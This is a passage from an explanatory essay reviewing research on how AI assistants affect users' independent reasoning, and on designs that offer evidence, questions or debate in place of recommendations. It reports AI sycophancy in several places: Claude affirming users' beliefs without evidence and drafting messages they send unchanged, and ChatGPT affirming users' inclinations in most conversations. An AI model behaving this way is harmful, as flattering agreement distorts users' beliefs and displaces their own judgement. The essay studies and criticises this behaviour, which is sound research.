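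Even a perfect version of that study would provide little evidence about lasting harm. People who write less of an essay themselves will probably show less brain activity while it is being written, just as people who take a taxi use their legs less. We would expect weaker connectivity during the task from both offloading and surrender.

### Personal decisions handed to Claude

Unlike puzzles and fractions, most questions that matter to people's independence don't have right answers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for users surrendering their reasoning to the assistant in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude during one week in December 2025. Both lead researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. An automated system classified the conversations so nobody had to read them.

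The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could disempower someone. Suppose a woman asks Claude about a quarrel with her sister. They would call it reality distortion if Claude confirmed, without evidence, that her sister is jealous of her. It would be value judgement distortion if Claude declared that self-respect matters more than keeping the peace, although she has always put her family first. It would be action distortion if Claude wrote a cold message that she sent unchanged, although it didn't express what she wanted to say.

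The researchers couldn't see what people really valued or what they did afterwards, so they mostly measured the potential for these harms. Severe potential was rare, occurring in about 1 conversation in 1,300 for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary. Mild cases, such as asking whether to send a message now, occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

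Rare events are hard to count with an imperfect classifier. The classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a "moderate" case rated "severe" would count as agreement. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, the sample contains about 1,150 severe cases of reality distortion. If the classifier wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those cases would be false alarms. It could also have missed cases. The figures are good enough to show that severe cases are unusual, but not to give a precise rate.

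Claude seldom pushed users into this. Users asked what to do, whether they were in the wrong, or exactly what to write, and usually accepted the reply. Reality distortion most often came from flattering agreement with what the user already believed, and action distortion from complete scripts, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them.

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more thumbs up than average. Ratings were lower than average when people seemed to have acted on a distorted value judgement or sent a message that wasn't really theirs. But people who seemed to have acted on false beliefs gave high ratings, presumably because they still held those beliefs.

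Those low ratings are less informative than they seem, because the researchers often identified such cases by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. Most users also never rate anything. The high ratings for the other conversations are more worrying, because developers use people's preferences to train assistants. When the researchers tested one of Anthropic's models of those preferences on 360 invented conversations, it did not favour disempowering replies much, but it did not discourage them either.

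Potential for disempowerment became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Users may have grown more trusting, or different people may have started leaving ratings, and the data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### When deferring is rational

Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their own results support this better than they point out. Their AI was wrong half the time, yet people with access to it still solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, compared with 46% for people working alone. If *a* is the share of puzzles on which the AI is right, and people behave as they did in the first experiment, then:

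percentage solved = 31.5 + 39.5 × *a*

People with access to the AI would solve more puzzles than people working alone as long as it was right more than 36% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would solve about 69% of the puzzles, while someone who copied its answer to every puzzle would solve 95%. At that accuracy, the participants' mistake would be relying on the AI too little.

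The track-record argument for deference is also the main objection to worrying about surrender. If the assistant is more accurate than its user, the user's scrutiny mainly introduces errors.

For a large class of questions the objection succeeds. If someone wants to know which train to catch or whether two medicines interact, has good grounds for trusting the source on that subject, and doesn't need to understand the answer, working it out alone would be vanity. Checking has a cost too, and we can estimate when it is worth paying:

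value of a check = chance the answer is wrong × cost of the mistake × chance the check catches it

Suppose a woman is choosing an insurance policy, and there is a 5% chance that her assistant has misread it. A mistake would cost her £2,000, and she would catch it half the time by reading the exclusions. Reading them would save her £50 on average, which is worth twenty minutes. If she asks whether a café is open, with the same chance of error, and a mistake would cost her a £5 bus fare, even a perfect check would save her only 25p on average.

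But she has to know roughly how likely the answer is to be wrong, which is hard to learn. If she has checked twenty of the assistant's answers and all were correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To be equally sure that it is below 1%, she would need about 300 correct answers in a row. Published test results can help, but they are based on other people's questions.

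An assistant's average accuracy can also hide a weakness. If one question in ten is unusual, an assistant that is right 95% of the time might be right on 99% of ordinary questions but only 59% of unusual ones. A person who is right 70% of the time on both kinds should trust herself on the unusual ones. Doing so would raise her overall accuracy by only about one percentage point, so she could usually ignore the difference, but it becomes important if the unusual questions are about her rare illness.

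People seem to have trouble noticing these weak spots. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, describes one who gave the AI the most control over the parts of a project they knew least about. The AI then changed so much at once that the student couldn't tell whether it was on the right track, and the program never worked as intended. Beginners, who have the most reason to want help, are also the least able to judge it. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people became better at rejecting wrong answers when they learned after each puzzle how they had done. The man with the boiler won't get that kind of feedback, because he will never see what his bills would have been with a heat pump.

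To defer rationally, a user must also be willing to trust neither themselves nor the assistant. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which wrong AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even though they earned money for accuracy. The AI was designed to be almost always wrong. With a mostly reliable assistant, answering instead of saying "I don't know" would usually be the right response, so the experiment shows a risk for some questions more than a general failing.

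The argument from accuracy is much weaker when the answer depends on what the user values. We can't test whether an assistant is better than the woman at deciding how much her sister matters to her, because there is no list of correct answers to check against. Defenders of deference can reply that other people sometimes see our lives more clearly than we do, and a friend who says a relationship is making someone miserable may well be right. But the friend has usually met both people, while the assistant has heard only one side of the quarrel, from someone who is upset. In the Claude conversations, reality distortion was most often about what somebody else was thinking.

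### Skills worth keeping

A series of decisions not to check may be unwise even if each one is sensible. If the woman stops reading insurance policies, her chance of catching a mistake might drop from a half to a tenth over the years. A check that was worth £50 would then be worth £10, and she would be right to skip it. Deferring would have become rational for her partly because she had deferred before. If the assistant is reliable and always available, losing the skill may do her little harm, but she will be badly placed to notice if the assistant gets worse or starts to favour one insurer.

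A user can't keep every skill in practice, and most aren't worth it. Sharma and colleagues sensibly suggest that losing a skill is disempowering only if people need it to see their situation accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values. Knowing roughly what an answer should look like is one such skill, because that is often how people catch mistakes. The man with the boiler can safely forget long multiplication, but he needs to know what he pays for electricity at night.

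Skills that other skills depend on are also worth keeping, or at least worth acquiring once. Liu and colleagues point out that a student who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra. An accountant who learned fractions thirty years ago and now uses a spreadsheet has already gained most of the benefit of learning them. An assistant that solves fraction problems can therefore be harmless to her but bad for a student who hasn't yet learned to solve them.

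An assistant can also replace a user's reasoning, though less obviously, when it writes to someone the user cares about. Someone who lets an assistant answer a complaint to the council loses very little. But when people write to a sister, they often discover whether they are angry or only hurt by finding the words, and a finished script takes away that chance. An assistant can leave that discovery to the user by asking what happened and what she hopes her sister will do.

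Keeping a skill may require doing some work without help, even when help would give a better result. Shaw and Nave cite an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, which suggests that their unaided performance got worse after they became used to AI. A hospital could have them do some examinations without it, but they might then miss growths they would have caught with its help. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid that risk to patients. Students can likewise turn down an assistant's answers on homework, where mistakes do little harm.

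## Evidence and questions instead of recommendations

A student who turns down an assistant's answers has to turn them down again every evening. Designers could spare her the effort by building an assistant that doesn't offer answers. Some have built software that gives users evidence about options they pick themselves, and others have built software that asks users questions. A few designs still make recommendations but require users to do some thinking before they can see or accept them.

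### Bluster and Prudence

In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) describes two friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always tells people what they should do, and then why. Prudence asks what they are thinking of doing and gives them evidence for and against it. If they suggest something else, she does the same for that, and she hardly ever gives her own opinion. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

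But most decision-support software works like Bluster. Miller calls this recommendation-driven support, and he doesn't think explanations fix it. If an assistant recommends one insurance plan and the woman asks why it didn't choose another, it will tell her what is wrong with the other plan, but not what is good about it or what is bad about the plan it recommended.

Miller's alternative is hypothesis-driven support, which he also calls evaluative AI. His example is a doctor examining a mark on a patient's skin, which could be any of seven conditions. The software highlights the three most likely without ranking them. The doctor suspects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, and selects it. She then sees that the mark's colour, its position on the back, the scarring and the occasional bleeding support her diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour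 count against it. She can look at the other two conditions in the same way, and she makes the diagnosis herself.

Offering evidence and questions is meant to fit the way experts already think. They tend to reach a few likely explanations by intuition and then test them one at a time. Miller cites Jenny Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

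Miller recommends the approach for fairly important decisions that people make rarely and must answer for. It would suit someone choosing health insurance once a year better than a moderator who judges hundreds of posts a day. He concedes that it doesn't help people work out how much each outcome matters to those affected. The woman with the bad knee would still have to decide for herself whether an operation was worth it.

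### Measuring the weight of evidence

To show evidence for and against an option, software needs a measure of how strongly each fact counts. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a statistical measure called the weight of evidence. For a piece of evidence *e* and a hypothesis *h*, it is:

weight of evidence = log [ P(*e* | *h*) ÷ P(*e* | not *h*) ]

Here P(*e* | *h*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(*e* | not *h*) is the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second. The weight is positive when this ratio is above 1, meaning the evidence is more likely if the hypothesis is true, and negative when the ratio is below 1.

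Suppose a man's heating has stopped working properly, and one such failure in five is due to a broken pump. The odds of a broken pump are then 1 to 4, or 0.25. He hears a grinding noise, which is three times as common with a broken pump as without one. But the upstairs radiators are still warm, which is only 0.6 times as common with a broken pump. Multiplying gives the new odds:

0.25 × 3 × 0.6 = 0.45

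Odds of 0.45 to 1 equal a probability of 0.45 ÷ 1.45, or 31%. The noise alone would have raised the probability from 20% to 43%, but the warm radiators partly offset that increase. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the software can show the noise as a bar of +1.10 and the radiators as a bar of −0.51, and the man can quickly see which counts for more.

The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the pump is broken. If the pump also vibrates whenever it grinds, the man learns nothing new from the vibration. Software that counted it as a second ratio of 3 would put the probability at 57%. Le and colleagues' model also assumes this independence, although two of the facts it uses, a house's age and the quality of its construction, are probably related.

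A display like this hides the recommendation without removing it. Le and colleagues explain that if all the options are equally likely at the start, the model would have predicted the one with the greatest total weight. A user who only adds up the bars will therefore reach the AI's answer with more work. She contributes her own knowledge when she recognizes that a piece of evidence deserves less weight than the model gives it. For example, a model might treat dense hair in a photograph of someone's skin as strong evidence for a diagnosis, but a doctor would know to ignore it.

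### Whether evidence alone improves decisions

Le and colleagues had 302 people judge whether each of 12 American houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and number of fireplaces. One group also saw the AI's prediction with the evidence about it, a second saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence about all three price ranges. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI's prediction was wrong for half of them.

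| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.290 |
| The same evidence, no prediction | 54% | 41% | 0.295 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53% | 24% | 0.267 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between how confident people were in an answer and whether it was right, so lower is better. People who saw evidence about every option did best, and they took no longer than the others. The middle group had trouble using the evidence because nobody had told them which price it was about.

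The advantage depends partly on how bad the AI was. Compared with showing the prediction, showing evidence on all three prices stopped people from following about 21 wrong predictions in every 100, but led them to miss about 7 right ones in every 100. If the AI is right on a share *a* of the houses, and everyone who avoids a wrong prediction picks the right price instead, the gain is:

extra correct answers per 100 = 20.6 × (1 − *a*) − 6.6 × *a*

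With an AI that is right half the time, people gain seven correct answers. The gain disappears once the AI is right about 76% of the time, and at 95% they lose five. In reality, some people who avoid a wrong prediction will pick another wrong price, so the gain would disappear at a lower accuracy. These figures also assume that people would treat a better AI the same way, which they might not if they noticed the improvement.

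Evidence can also mislead people as effectively as a recommendation. In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 people to explain their choices. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and a high price had strong evidence against it. Every participant chose medium, but the actual price was in the high range.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reported a less favourable result. In the study, 375 people in Germany saw 20 facts about each of four real individuals, including their age, education and sick days, and estimated how likely each was to earn more than the median income. More accurate estimates earned a larger bonus, up to £6. One group had no help. Three others saw either a recommendation, the evidence for and against, or both. A fifth could open the evidence by clicking a button, as Miller's idea of user control suggests.

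The fifth group had the worst Brier score, 0.230, only slightly better than the 0.25 people would get by answering 50% every time. People without help scored 0.200, and those who saw only a recommendation did best with 0.173. The differences between the five groups were not statistically significant. Each person made only four estimates, so the scores are noisy, and the experiment could have missed a small benefit or harm. The fifth group also spent about 52 seconds on each estimate, compared with 41 seconds for people who had no help or only a recommendation.

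Only 63% of the people who could open the evidence did so in every round. When participants later described how they had decided, those without help mentioned about three facts on average, and those with the buttons mentioned 1.6. Kornowicz suspects that people with AI had offloaded some of the thinking, but they may also have mentioned fewer facts because they had the AI to write about.

The two experiments differ in several ways that might explain the conflict. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically and had no group without AI, so their result can't show that evidence is better than no help. They also deliberately made their AI wrong much more often. Kornowicz's model was right about 15 of the 20 people in his sample, so there was less to gain from ignoring it. Neither experiment tested the situation Miller had in mind, where experts make decisions they have to answer for.

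### The same accuracy with a lower threshold

Two people can have similar accuracy and still make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose two bank clerks each check 100 fraudulent payments and 100 honest ones. The first flags 80 of the frauds and 20 of the honest payments. The second flags 90 of the frauds and 34 of the honest payments. The first makes 40 mistakes and the second makes 44, so their accuracy is nearly the same, but the second troubles many more honest customers.

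Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with the problem of spotting faint signals, describes this difference with two numbers. Sensitivity measures how well someone can tell the two kinds of case apart. The criterion measures how much evidence they require before saying yes:

sensitivity = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

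The hit rate is the share of frauds flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest payments flagged. Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Z(0.50) is 0, Z(0.80) is 0.84 and Z(0.20) is −0.84. The first clerk therefore has a sensitivity of 1.68 and a neutral criterion of 0. For the second clerk, Z(0.90) is 1.28 and Z(0.34) is −0.41, so his sensitivity is almost the same, at 1.69, but his criterion is −0.43. He is just as good at recognising fraud but needs less evidence to flag a payment. If 100 payments in 10,000 were fraudulent, he would catch ten more frauds than the first clerk and flag almost 1,400 more honest payments.

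In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures to look for effects that accuracy scores would not show. They showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set. Some people had no help. Others got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A final group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

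Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But compared with people who had no help, the criterion was 0.19 lower among those who saw only a recommendation and 0.34 lower among those who also saw an explanation. It was still 0.21 lower among people who had the exploration tools as well as a recommendation. Among people who explored the evidence without a recommendation, it was only 0.09 lower, which was not statistically significant. This group was also the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

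The result is weaker than the title suggests. Benk and Miller compared each group with the people who had no help, but didn't report a comparison between recommendations and evidence. The criterion was only 0.10 lower for a bare recommendation than for evidence alone, and with standard errors of 0.06, a gap that size could easily be due to chance. The 0.25 gap between evidence alone and a recommendation with an explanation is much more convincing.

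The lower threshold also may not have been a bias. The baseline criterion was 1.16, far above neutral, so people were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. Recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and in a word puzzle neither does any. For a forensic analyst who might accuse an innocent person, even a small drop in the threshold would matter, and someone who checked only her accuracy would not notice it.

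### A tutor instead of an adviser

Evidence is most useful when someone already has an option in mind and relevant facts exist. A voter who is unsure what he wants from a rent cap may get more help from a question. Koralus uses the philosophy tutor as his model for an assistant that asks such questions.

Koralus holds that a good tutor makes sure the student knows the main positions and questions in the subject, then helps him reach a view that can stand up to those questions. She doesn't try to convert him, and a beginner who hasn't read her work often can't tell what she believes. Tutor and student may still disagree at the end, because some answers rest on intuitions that neither can break down further, and both views may be in erotetic equilibrium. Koralus remarks that a philosophy student can reject a supervisor's position in a dissertation and still have a career.

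An assistant built on this model would take its questions from inquiry complexes, the sets of questions that a community thinks a sound judgement should survive. Suppose the voter says he will support the cap because rents are too high. The assistant might find that he has thought about current tenants but not about new building, and ask what he expects developers to do. If his answer changes his mind, it would follow up on his new view. If not, it would move to the next important question, stopping when the rest were unlikely to change his view. Koralus wants the assistant to help people reach a stable view with as little mental effort as possible.

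Koralus also sets conditions about privacy and control. An assistant that takes part in someone's private deliberation needs stricter privacy than a system that handles only what they say in public, or they will start censoring their own thoughts. Only the user should be able to change its settings. Koralus reports no test of these proposals. A researcher could start by checking whether, a month later, people who had talked to such an assistant were better at answering a new objection than people who had read a good article.

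### Questions, provocations and other prompts

Teachers have long sorted Socratic questions into types. A taxonomy quoted in *Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI* (2025), a plan for testing an AI tutor, includes clarifying questions and questions about assumptions, reasons and evidence, consequences, and the question itself. The voter might be asked "What do you mean by affordable?", "What are you assuming about landlords?" or "What would be an example?" *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) adapts the method for people who get recommendations from software, starting with doctors. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues discussed this taxonomy with two medical and three educational researchers but didn't test it on decisions.

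Valdemar Danry and colleagues had an AI phrase its explanations as questions instead of statements, which improved people's logical discernment, according to *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025). If someone argues that a rent cap works because rents fell after another city introduced one, an assistant could state that the fall may have had other causes. Or it could ask, "If rents fell after the cap, does it follow that the cap lowered them?" The answer is fairly obvious, so the question still conveys the AI's judgement, but the user has to draw the conclusion herself.

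Drosos and colleagues tested what they call provocations, which are criticisms attached to an AI's suggestions. Their software helps people make shortlists by suggesting factors for ranking the candidates. Beneath each factor, a provocation of one or two sentences points out a risk, a bias or an alternative. For example, if the software suggests "years of experience" to a hiring manager, the provocation might be that this penalises people who took time off to raise children. The study compared people who worked with and without provocations and found signs that the provocations led them to think critically, including about their own thinking. It had only 24 participants and was mainly about how they experienced the provocations, so it can't show whether they made better shortlists. Their reactions depended on things like how urgent the task was, how much they knew, and whether they could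 act on the criticism.

An assistant can also start from the user's own reasoning. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people make investment decisions with two AI systems. One recommended what to do, while the other built on the user's written reasons, for example by pointing out facts they had overlooked. The system that built on users' reasons fitted better into their thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, but the recommending system gave them more new ideas and took less effort to use. The difference in new ideas makes sense, because an assistant that builds on someone's own ideas is less likely to suggest something they would never have considered.

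When someone faces a major personal decision, what they have overlooked may have little to do with facts. *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for people facing choices such as whether to move for a job. Each of 128 participants first wrote down their thoughts about a real decision. The software sorted these thoughts into feelings and values, outside circumstances, and past experience. It then asked about whichever kind the person had neglected, or asked them to say more about a thought they had barely developed. A comparison group talked to an assistant that had the same goals but did not keep a sorted record of their thoughts.

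People who used the first assistant mixed analysis, emotion and experience more in their writing, and felt that it gave them broader support. Everyone who used the comparison assistant wrote in mostly analytical language. However, the researchers measured this mix by counting types of words, and people asked about their feelings will naturally use more emotional words. Nobody made a decision during the study, so we can't tell from it whether the questions helped anyone decide.

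### Making people think before they accept

The designs in the best-known experiment on slowing people down all included a recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing it. The researchers call these last three designs cognitive forcing functions.

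When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the forcing designs and 49% for people with no AI. Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing designs and 56% without them, which is no real difference. People using the designs must therefore have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether deciding first is better than waiting.

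Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answer. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged an X-ray before seeing the AI's advice made less use of it, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

Asking people to justify their decisions in writing has given better results. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had students at an American university draft a data analysis proposal. An AI then suggested eight revisions to each draft, four of them deliberately bad. One cited invented references, and another recommended irrelevant data. All 129 students in the main comparison had to accept or reject each suggestion, and about half, chosen at random, also had to write a short reason each time.

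Students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the bad suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They accepted 86% of the good suggestions, compared with 81%, a difference that was not significant. If we count accepting a good suggestion as a hit and accepting a bad one as a false alarm, their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell good suggestions from bad, was about 1.3, compared with about 0.5 for the others.

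It is unclear why this worked, because many of the reasons students gave were thin. They accepted bad suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and some rejected every bad suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary". They had to write something whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so they weren't rejecting suggestions just to avoid typing. Perhaps having to write even a poor reason made them read the suggestion properly. They still accepted two in five bad suggestions, and Tao and colleagues tested them in a single class activity.

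Tutors that give hints delay the answer. The GPT-4 tutor in the maths experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did less harm than unrestricted access, but that doesn't mean it taught more than ordinary practice would. The comparison was at least randomised, unlike Liu and colleagues' comparison of people who asked for hints with people who asked for answers.

An assistant may be able to protect people's skills even when it gives an answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that contrast the AI's reasoning with the answer a person would probably have given. For the man comparing a boiler with a heat pump, such an explanation might begin with the daytime electricity price he was likely to assume. These explanations improved people's decision-making skills more than the usual one-sided explanations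 did, and their decisions were no less accurate. Contrastive explanations may work because they correct the mistake the person was about to make, which a general account of the AI's reasoning might leave out.

### Time, annoyance and people who want answers

All of this takes time. In Benk and Miller's experiment, exploring the evidence added about 20 seconds to each decision, or 33 minutes a day for someone who makes 100 decisions. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, students who chose selectively among the suggestions took a median of about five minutes if they had to give reasons and two minutes if they didn't. Someone choosing a pension can spare three more minutes, but a nurse with a full ward might not be able to, and might do more good by spending them with a patient.

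People are also more willing to say they want a friend like Prudence than to use software that behaves like her. Miller's audience judged a description of two friends, but participants in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had to use the software, and they found the forcing designs more complex than immediate suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, likewise notes that evaluative AI takes more effort and that decision-makers may prefer simple recommendations. A company that removed the answers from its assistant would probably lose users to a competitor that kept them.

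Forcing designs may mainly benefit the people who need them least. Buçinca and colleagues report that on the complete task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, the designs mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. But when the AI was wrong, people who enjoy such thinking less also improved, and their rate of finding the right ingredient rose from 9% to 26%. They liked the forcing designs no less than immediate suggestions, while people who enjoy effortful thinking preferred the immediate suggestions.

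Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found a similar problem with an AI that sometimes gave no advice. People made a series of personal finance decisions, and some participants received AI advice on only part of the series. Those who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they got, apparently because they had less to weigh, while those who didn't tended to accept less. The advice was always sound, so an assistant that holds back could lose beginners' trust just when it has useful advice for them.

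Prompts to reflect can also take over the user's thinking. Fan, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI*, held a workshop in which 18 students used ChatGPT alongside a second AI that commented on how they were using it. The second AI was meant to preserve the students' control over their learning, but it also decided when and how they should reflect. It competed with the task for their attention, and when it commented immediately, students could lose the chance to notice a problem themselves. In earlier work with the same tool, students were often less willing to reflect once ChatGPT had given them a finished answer. Fan and colleagues want users to control the timing and amount of such feedback. That would make it less annoying, but the students who most need a prompt might be the first to turn it off.

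### Steering with true evidence and fair questions

An assistant that never recommends anything can still influence the user's conclusion by choosing what to show. In the example of the broken pump, the two pieces of evidence together gave a probability of 31%. If the software had shown only the grinding noise, the man would have reached 43%, and with only the warm radiators he would have reached 13%. Everything on the screen would still have been true, and because he had done the reasoning himself, he might have been more confident in the result than in a recommendation.

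Narrowing the options has a similar effect. Miller's skin cancer software highlights three of the seven conditions, and a doctor in a hurry may never look at the other four. If the patient has one of those, carefully weighing the evidence for the first three won't help. The software could let the doctor add a condition, but she would have to think of it herself.

Koralus's tutor also has this power, because her own opinion guides which questions she raises. At a minimum, Koralus says, she makes sure the student considers the key questions she believes her own view answers best. He thinks this is compatible with the student's independence because the student may answer them differently. But a tutor who supports rent caps may not think to ask about the supply of new flats. The student's view could then hold up against all her questions and still fail against the first one from someone else.

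A fixed, public list of questions would make such gaps easier to find, since landlords and tenants could both inspect it and object to omissions. Evidence is harder to list in advance. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that several AI models with different sources and styles of reasoning should supply evidence and deliberate about it together. The models would use computational argumentation, which formally represents arguments and the conflicts between them, so that people could see and contest each step. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiment. The models would also need to differ in what they had learned, because models trained on the same documents might all leave out the same fact.

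## Assistants that present debate and opposing arguments

Asking someone who disagrees with a source is one way to find out what it left out. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people who never hear the best objections to an opinion hold it as a "dead dogma", even when it is true. They remember the conclusion but not the grounds for it. For example, a tenant may support a rent cap because everyone on her street does. She may well be right, but she can't say what would change her mind and might be unable to answer a well-prepared landlord.

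Mill expected real opposition to fade as people came to agree on more things, and he wanted teachers to invent a substitute that would press the difficulties of a question on a learner as if they came from "a dissentient champion, eager for his conversion". A language model can now do this at any time, on almost any subject. But Mill also thought people should hear objections from someone who believes them, because anyone else tends to state them feebly. An assistant told to take a side is playing a part, so it may also state them feebly.

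Assistants seldom object unless someone tells them to. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first talked it over with ChatGPT and some with another participant. ChatGPT affirmed the person's inclination in 87% of conversations, and human advisers did so in 47%. ChatGPT never openly challenged that inclination, and human advisers challenged it in only 3% of conversations.

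Designers who want people to encounter more opposing arguments have tried three arrangements. An assistant can argue against a person or group, two assistants can argue opposite sides in front of the user, or a single assistant can mediate between people who already disagree.

### Arguing against the group

A "devil's advocate" was originally a Catholic official who argued against making someone a saint. Committees have borrowed the idea, but a colleague who doesn't believe the case often argues it badly and may worry about what the others will think of her. A language model can take the role without this social risk.

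Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, tested an AI devil's advocate with 350 people in 120 small groups. Each group saw an AI model's predictions of whether eight defendants would reoffend within two years, then made its own. The researchers had trained that model on data without Black defendants who had few previous crimes. It was right about only 37.5% of such defendants in the experiment, compared with 62.5% of the others. Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the rest, GPT-3.5 argued against either the AI model's prediction or the group's majority opinion. It either raised three criticisms at the start or kept replying throughout the discussion.

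Of the four versions, only the one that kept arguing against the AI's prediction made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which is at most about seven percentage points for answers that are either right or wrong. This is weak evidence, because a difference that large would appear about 5% of the time if the version had no effect. If none of the four had an effect, at least one would still show such a difference nearly one time in five.

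The improvement also came mainly from the defendants for whom the AI was more reliable. Groups needed the most help with the other defendants, but the devil's advocate had no information about how the researchers had trained the AI, so it couldn't point out that the AI was less reliable for them.

Groups with this devil's advocate argued longer than groups without one. Their members performed best of any condition but rated their own performance lowest. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant argument caused discomfort. A company that chose between these versions by users' ratings of their own performance would have rejected the most accurate one.

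A facilitator that argues only when it seems useful has produced stronger results. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person had information the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and could summarise it, prompt a quiet member to speak, or argue for another candidate if people were agreeing too quickly. It never saw the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't hint at the answer. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of the groups with a facilitator, compared with 32.6% of those without.

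The experiment doesn't show how much the devil's advocate contributed, because the facilitator could send all three kinds of message. A group also counted as correct only if every member voted for the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, whether or not they chose the best one. When the facilitator messaged each person privately, groups shared only slightly more of the important private facts about the best candidate than groups without help (an average of 1.9, against 1.7). Some of the gain may therefore have come from persuading the last dissenter rather than from working out who was best.

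A devil's advocate can also support someone who really disagrees. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 Korean groups, each with three senior members and one junior member who held the minority view. When an AI posted its own objections to the majority view, the juniors felt less isolated and more satisfied. In another version, the juniors could also send their objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and mixed them with its own. The seniors discounted these messages because they came from a machine, and the juniors felt ignored. Mill might have predicted this, since the only person who believed the objections was making them through an AI that the others didn't take seriously.

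### Two advocates before one judge

Researchers proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that telling a convincing lie in a debate would be harder than exposing one. In one later experiment, non-expert judges reached 88% accuracy on difficult reading questions after watching such debates.

Those judges had no strong feelings about the answers. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 Americans with firm views about Covid-19, half mainstream and half sceptical, to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing references, and the judge could question either. In the comparison condition, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one side, which was correct about half the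 time.

After the debates, people were right 70.1% of the time, up from 63.2% beforehand. After talking to the single adviser, they were right 60.0% of the time, down from 61.4%. People with mainstream views were about 15 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing the adviser. For sceptics the difference was about five points and not statistically significant.

The single adviser was a weak competitor, because it argued for falsehoods about half the time. The results in this condition depended heavily on whether it was right:

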